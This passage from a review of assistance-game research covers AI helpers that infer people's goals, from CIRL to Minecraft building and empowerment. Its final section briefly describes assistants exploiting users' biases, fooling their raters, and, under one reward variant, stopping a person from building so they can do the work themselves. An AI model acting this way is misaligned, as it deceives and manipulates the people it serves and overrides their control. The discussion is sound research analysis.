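People also volunteer information, especially if they know that a helper is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot always aims to give the person what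 they want, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for them rather than to want coffee itself.

In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
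|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a person who knows that the robot is learning does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04, because the robot can then infer that the two are worth nearly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the person should do this whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

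Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them, but they may not. If the woman who takes the ramp knows that her phone is learning from her route, she might climb the stairs once to show that she can. A helper that treated this as an ordinary choice would take it as evidence that she likes stairs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who guided a robot across a grid. A person who tried only to collect the most reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who chose an informative path visited other good areas too, and the robot then did better on its own. The robot learned most when it expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the path. If it expected perfection, too many different rewards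 predicted the same path.

Solving such a game exactly is very hard because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the whole history. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows θ, and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

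*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which a person can reveal the goal with a single action, by choosing between actions that are equally good for the task. For example, two people building with blocks could agree that starting on the left means a tower and starting on the right means a wall. An observer that considers only how well each start serves the task could not learn the goal from this choice. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method on a simple block-building task, and it depends on both sides reasoning about the signal in the same way.

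*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the harder problem of how the two players can learn to cooperate well over repeated games. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant cannot list every possible house, so a neural network predicts which kind of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant learns to act by using those predictions to search through possible futures.

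The researchers also needed a realistic model of the person, and assuming that people act almost optimally did not produce one. After five minutes, simulated builders trained only to finish the house had completed about 96% of it, while real people had completed 42%. A model that only imitated recorded players was too slow, completing 17%. They chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 44% and also predicted people's individual actions fairly well.

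With this simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

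This is good evidence that a helper can act on uncertain inferences without listing every possibility. But building a house in Minecraft is a fairly forgiving task, because every block is either right or wrong, the person can see the plan throughout, and a mistake takes one action to undo.

### Half an instruction

People usually tell helpers what they want, but they leave a lot out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines what someone says with what they do. In one of its puzzles, a player asks for a red key when there are three, and the direction they have walked shows which one they need. In another, a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so a good helper fetches both.

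The CLIPS system assumes that the player has worked out a plan for both of them and that the instruction mentions part of it. A language model estimates how likely the player's words would be under each plan, and inverse planning does the same for the player's movements. The system then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

That action can differ from the best one for the most likely goal. Suppose the player wants the blue gem with probability 55% and the green gem with probability 45%, and asks the helper to unlock "the red door" when there are two red doors. Opening the first leaves 4 steps to the blue gem but 12 to the green one, for an average of 7.6. The helper should open the second, which leaves 6 steps to either gem. Both CLIPS and people made this kind of choice in one of the puzzles.

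Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a helper can mistake its own inaction for evidence about what the player wants. If it assumes that the player's plan covers both of them, and it has stood still so far, it may conclude that the player must want something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the player's words and actions. It treats its own actions as interventions, like the "do" in P(a | do(z)).

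The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four possible gems. In some puzzles the evidence fits more than one gem, so no observer could reach 100%.

| Who infers the goal | Probability given to the right gem | Length of the resulting plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 1.00 |
| CLIPS with words only | 55% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 31% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V, shown a picture and the instruction | 29% | not measured |
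| People | 67% | not measured |

CLIPS also chose nearly the same forms of help as 100 human participants, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more useful because it shows that words and actions together reveal much more than either does alone. But CLIPS considers every goal in turn, which is feasible for four gems but not for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It also never asks questions. REVOIR, which shares an author with CLIPS, is meant to overcome that limitation.

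### Advising someone whose goals and biases are both unknown

So far the helper has mostly known how the person makes decisions and has had to infer only what they want. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, consider a helper that knows neither. It suggests actions, and the person remains free to ignore them. In their model, the person first thinks of an action a and then switches to the suggestion a′ with probability

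P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Q is the value the person places on each action, including any mistakes they make about it, so a rejected suggestion is informative but ambiguous. The person may not want what the helper suggested, or may be biased against it.

One task was to plan a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of the simulated planners refused to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route, however much they would have enjoyed it. If such a planner rejects a museum 800 metres away, a helper that doesn't account for this bias will conclude that the planner dislikes museums. If the helper allows for the bias, it could first suggest a café halfway there, which would bring the museum within range.

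From 18 interactions onwards, planners with this kind of advice had significantly better trips than those with any of the alternatives, such as a helper that watched for a while and then took over. Inferring whether a planner had the bias also worked better than assuming that everybody had it or that nobody did. In the second task, managing a shop's stock, the simulated managers overestimated or underestimated demand.

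| Who made the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Helper, after watching the manager | 165.6 |
| Manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| Helper that already knew the manager's goals | 187.6 |

For the day trips, De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the planner's ability to reject bad suggestions. If a helper that acts for somebody misjudges their goals, the mistake takes effect at once, whereas people usually ignore a mistaken suggestion from an adviser. This protection fails if people follow bad advice, as some biases may lead them to do.

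The helper had a correct model of how the simulated people made decisions and only had to infer its unknown values. The experiments therefore show that a helper can learn goals and biases at the same time if it has the right kind of model. A helper with the wrong kind could still be confident in false inferences.

### When each side is reading the other

A helper and a person who work side by side also have to avoid getting in each other's way. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies this with artificial cooks that share a kitchen and cannot talk. To make a salad, they have to chop a tomato and lettuce and put both on one plate. Each cook uses inverse planning to infer which jobs the others are doing. It then takes a different job, or joins in if a job needs two cooks, for instance because a counter separates the tomatoes from the knife.

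| How the cooks divide the work | Steps with two cooks | Steps with three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Start with sensible expectations and update them | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Start with sensible expectations and never update them | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Start with no expectations and update them | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never share a job | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignore what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, most of the benefit came from sensible starting expectations, for example that people will do the quickest available job first. Watching the other cook added little. Watching helped more with three cooks, and for recipes they could complete in several orders. Sixty people also watched short scenes from these kitchens and judged who was doing what. Their judgments agreed better with the full method than with any of the alternatives.

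A person in the kitchen would also make inferences about the helper. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fire that a person and a robot can put out only if one fetches a hydrant and the other an extinguisher. The hydrant is closer to the person. A robot that expects the person to take the closest tool will take the long walk to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the robot can head for the hydrant, and the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher, which is quicker overall.

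The researchers first found that people are hard to predict and not very good at telling what a machine is trying to do. In a grid game, a model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted only 45% of their moves, while a model trained on other players' moves predicted 79%. When 300 people watched software move around the grid and guessed which of two goals it was heading for, they were right only 55% to 60% of the time. They did much better when the researchers had trained the software to make its goal obvious from its moves.

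In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners, and both players had to reach matching goals without speaking. Teams did best with the partner that took into account what people would infer from its movements. Simulations suggest this approach might backfire when people ignore their partner. With simulated people who watched their partner, this design scored 0.77 and the next best scored 0.66. With simulated people who ignored their partner, it scored 0.58, while a design that assumed they would ignore it scored 0.63. A helper therefore needs to infer whether the person is paying attention before it relies on its movements as hints.

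All these games assume that both sides want the same result. When they don't, a cooperative agent also has to infer whether the other side is cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that values other players' payoffs in proportion to its belief that they follow the same principle:

U_i = R_i + Σ R_j × B_ij

R_i is the agent's own payoff, R_j is player j's payoff, and B_ij is the probability the agent assigns to player j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Suppose Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gets 3. He starts out 50% confident that Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, so giving is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 to him, and he gives. If Alice then keeps everything when it is her turn, his confidence falls to a few per cent and he stops giving. But if Bob had refused first, Alice's refusal could be a fair response to his. To judge whether it was, he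 has to consider what she believed about him.

In simulated evolution, this agent became the most common type if each pair met at least three times. It also spread when players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with others. It sustained cooperation under more conditions than fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, especially when players often made mistakes. But when players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw, selfish players won.

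These simulations show how theory of mind could support cooperation between agents with separate interests, although each agent began with a complete list of the types it might meet. The simulations are a poor guide to how a helper should treat the person it serves, because a helper that withdrew whenever somebody seemed selfish would abandon people who only seemed that way because they were tired or short of money.

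### Can a helper do without knowing what people want?

Some researchers think a helper should increase a person's options instead of guessing their goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) proposes rewarding an assistant for a person's *empowerment*, their ability to control what happens around them. The paper shows cases where this works better than inferring a goal because the goal is ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. For the woman at the office, the assistant would clear ice from both the ramp and the stairs, which helps her whatever her reason for taking the ramp.

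Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that empowerment sets a lower limit on a measure of how well the person being assisted will do by their own standards. An assistant that increases empowerment therefore raises that limit, even if it never learns what those standards are.

The proof assumes that the person cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present, and that every pattern of rewards is equally likely. The second assumption is a prior over what people want, and a poor one for someone the helper has known for a year. If Janice has twenty jars on the high shelf and the helper has time to move only one, empowerment gives it little reason to choose the coffee. More options can also do harm. The owner of the smart pantry bought small bags of Doritos to have fewer options. Empowerment seems most useful when the posterior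 is still spread over many goals, or when the helper suspects that the right goal is not among them.

A different objection is that preferences are the wrong target, however well a helper infers them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would have to agree on. An assistance game assumes that the person has a fixed θ and knows it, but people often work out what they want as they go. They may also want things that a helper should refuse. If someone in the woman's office would like to park a bicycle across the ramp every morning, the building's assistant shouldn't arrange it just because he wants it very much.

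This changes what the helper should aim for more than what it has to infer. An assistant with a duty to keep the building accessible still has to find out who can't climb stairs, though it might need to know less about people's tastes and more about their capacities.

### The same posterior in other hands

A detailed account of someone's limits is also useful to anyone who wants to exploit that person. Only U in the decision rule at the start of this section concerns the person's interests, so somebody could replace it with a seller's profit and keep the same posterior and the same predictions of how the person will respond. The travel adviser that suggests a café so that a planner will consider a museum could use the same method to lead the planner to a shop that pays it a commission. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person could exploit their biases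 to weaken their control.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove one incentive for such behaviour. Developers often train assistants to produce responses that people rate highly. This can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, according to work from 2024 and 2025 that the researchers cite. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

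That is a good argument about what to train for, but it has limits. The Minecraft study did not test for deception, and its researchers could calculate the true reward only because they had chosen the house. A developer who has to estimate the reward from people's behaviour could get it wrong, which would give the assistant a reason to pursue the wrong thing. Even a small change to the reward can matter. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed or removed itself, and noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work. The choice of training method also cannot stop a company from making the assistant serve someone other than its user.

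Letting people reject an assistant's suggestions gives them some protection, but the people who most need that protection get the least of it. For example, someone who forgets what they decided this morning may not notice that an assistant is talking them out of it.

Surveillance is a problem even if the helper never manipulates anybody. An assistant that adjusts its reminders to a person's memory has to estimate how fast they forget, and an employer or insurer might want to see that estimate. A helper that calculates the value of information has some protection built in, because it has no reason to collect anything that wouldn't change what it does. Janice's helper needs the record of what she drank only to decide whether to move the coffee, so it could delete the record afterwards. But the calculation ignores the loss of privacy unless somebody includes it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let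 users set how much weight the helper gives to the effort of reading and answering questions. A developer could also let users set a weight for being watched.
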